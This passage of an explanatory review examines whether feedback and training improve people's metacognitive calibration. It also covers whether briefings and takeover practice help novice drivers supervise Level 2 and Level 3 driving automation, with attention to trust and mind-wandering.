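People who received feedback on their confidence became better calibrated, and the gain carried over to new images and to a memory test they had not practised. Part of the gain was a shift of the kind in the table, since their confidence jumped in the first training session and stayed high. But Carpenter and colleagues also found a rise in the M-ratio, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, given how good the person is at the task. In their simulations, raising everyone's confidence improved the calibration score but lowered the M-ratio, so they argue that the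 rise in M-ratio reflects better insight. The evidence that this rise carried over to the memory test was inconclusive.

Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022) dispute that in *Metacognitive Improvement*. They reanalysed the data and found that the M-ratio rose between the pre-training test and the first training session, but rose no further, relative to the other group, over the remaining seven sessions. Confidence jumped within the first five trials of training, too soon for practice to have caused it.

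Rouy and colleagues blame two changes made when training began. The first test offered no reward for good ratings, but the training sessions did. The meaning of the scale also changed. With two images to choose from, a pure guess is right half the time, so people would naturally use 1 to mean "I'm guessing". Under the scoring rule, a 1 meant "I'm certain I was wrong", which people rarely are. This gave them a reason to stop using the lower ratings, and the researchers argue that concentrating ratings at the top of the scale can raise the M-ratio artificially.

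They then repeated the training with rewards in every session and a scale on which 1 meant a 50% chance of being right. The M-ratio did not improve relative to the original control group. The data were about six times as likely if training had no effect as if it had one.

Their replication isn't decisive either. It had only 18 people, out of 69 who completed at least the first session, and its control group came from the earlier experiment. The participants also received detailed instructions about the scoring before they gave their first ratings, so any improvement from the instructions alone would have happened before the first measurement. The replication is therefore better evidence against slow improvement through practice than against a quick benefit from instruction.

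A larger study had a similar result on practice. In *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition*, Haddara and Rahnev (2022) had 443 people judge whether a grid contained more Xs or Os, and told about half of them after each trial whether they had been right. Another 75 people did the same for seven days, 500 trials a day. Feedback made no difference to how well people's confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. But with feedback, people who were better at the task were more reliably the ones with higher overall confidence.

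This would be enough to correct drivers who overestimate their attention. It wouldn't help them notice which minutes of a journey they missed, and a supervisor needs to know that while there is still time to look up. But people in this experiment learned only whether their answers were right and got no score for their confidence.

Other kinds of mental practice might help. Carpenter and colleagues cite work by Baird and colleagues in which meditation made people's confidence about their memory more accurate. But comparing shapes or meditating is very different from watching a motorway. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, conclude from meta-analyses that training general mental abilities has no overall effect on tasks unlike those practised. Self-judgement could be an exception, because people who judge themselves accurately in one task tend to do so in others. *Is There a G Factor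 for Metacognition?* found that self-judgement relies partly on resources shared across tasks and partly on ones specific to each task.

### Training people to use automation

No study seems to have shown that training people to judge their own attention makes them better at supervising automation. The drivers in the FOCAL and test-track studies steered by hand. Two experiments from 2026 trained people to use driving automation but didn't measure how accurately those people judged their attention.

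The first study took place in a simulator at the Japan Automobile Research Institute, with 55 drivers who had never used a Level 2 system. Each heard a five-minute briefing. Twenty were told only the minimum a manual would contain, 15 learned how the system senses the road and what it can do, and 20 learned mainly about its limits, such as poor visibility in fog. They then supervised the car for 15 minutes at about 80 km/h, until the car ahead braked too hard for the system and they had to take over.

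On a scale from 0 to 100, average trust rose from about 54 before the briefing to about 68 after the drive, with no significant difference between the briefing groups. Trust apparently depended more on what drivers saw the car do than on what they were told about it.

The drivers who learned how the system works spent longer looking at the car's display. Their median takeover time was 2.1 seconds, compared with 2.8 for those who learned about its limits, a difference of about 14 metres at 80 km/h. However, they were not significantly faster than the drivers with the minimal briefing, and the published table of takeover times lists 21 people in a group of 20, so the exact figures need some caution. Drivers also can't watch the road while they look at the display, so more time spent on it isn't obviously better supervision.

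The researchers had expected the briefing about limits to work best. They suggest that it led drivers to expect trouble only in fog or rain, but the simulated weather was fine. If so, the briefing may have taught drivers that they didn't need to worry in good weather.

After the takeover, drivers estimated how much of the time they had been thinking about things unrelated to driving. Those whose trust had grown more reported more mind-wandering (correlation 0.30, 95% interval 0.03 to 0.52). The researchers take this as a sign that people supervise the car less closely as their trust in it grows. They relied on drivers' own reports because others can't directly observe mind-wandering, but acknowledged that reports made from memory can be wrong. Drivers may also have failed to notice some lapses, and having just braked in an emergency may have affected their estimates. Mind-wandering could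 also have increased trust, if drivers who noticed themselves daydreaming concluded that the car had managed well without them.

The same data can be used to check the drivers' reports. For 24 seconds around the moment another car cut in, the researchers recorded where the drivers looked. Those who kept returning their eyes to the road ahead reported less mind-wandering, with correlations of −0.33 and −0.36 for two measures of how organised their scanning was. Level 2 drivers' reports of their own attention therefore seem to reflect their eye movements to some extent. The correlations are modest, but they compare 24 seconds of gaze with a judgement about 15 minutes, which would weaken them even if reports and gaze matched closely. With only 15 to 20 people in each group, the experiment was too small to show whether any briefing made drivers' reports match their gaze better.

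In the other experiment, *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*, Wang, Wang and colleagues trained 48 new drivers for Level 3 in three groups of 16. The first group learned only how to operate the system. The second also learned about distraction, the system's limits and their legal responsibilities. The third had all of this training and then practised taking over four times, with immediate feedback on their speed and accuracy. In the test, the drivers did arithmetic or a memory task on a screen until the car gave them six or ten seconds' notice of roadworks or fog.

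Both groups with extra training took control about 0.8 seconds sooner than the group with basic instruction. Practice made drivers no faster than lessons alone, but it helped them stay closer to the centre of the lane than drivers with basic instruction. As in the Japanese experiment, trust did not differ between the groups.

The training may mainly have persuaded these drivers to supervise the car when they could have looked away, and may not have made them better at switching back to the road. Before the takeover request, those who had practised spent 23 percentage points less of their time looking at the screen than the group with basic instruction, and they finished fewer of the arithmetic problems. Drivers who are already watching the road have less need to switch their attention back to it. Wang and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by DeGuzman and Donmez in which drivers took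 over faster after training that stressed their responsibility than after training about the system's limits.

The drivers who had practised also reported a lower workload during takeovers. That could mean taking over had become easier, or that they had grown comfortable with it faster than they had improved at it, as happened with skid control. Wang and colleagues timed every takeover, so they could have distinguished these explanations by asking drivers beforehand how quickly they expected to respond.
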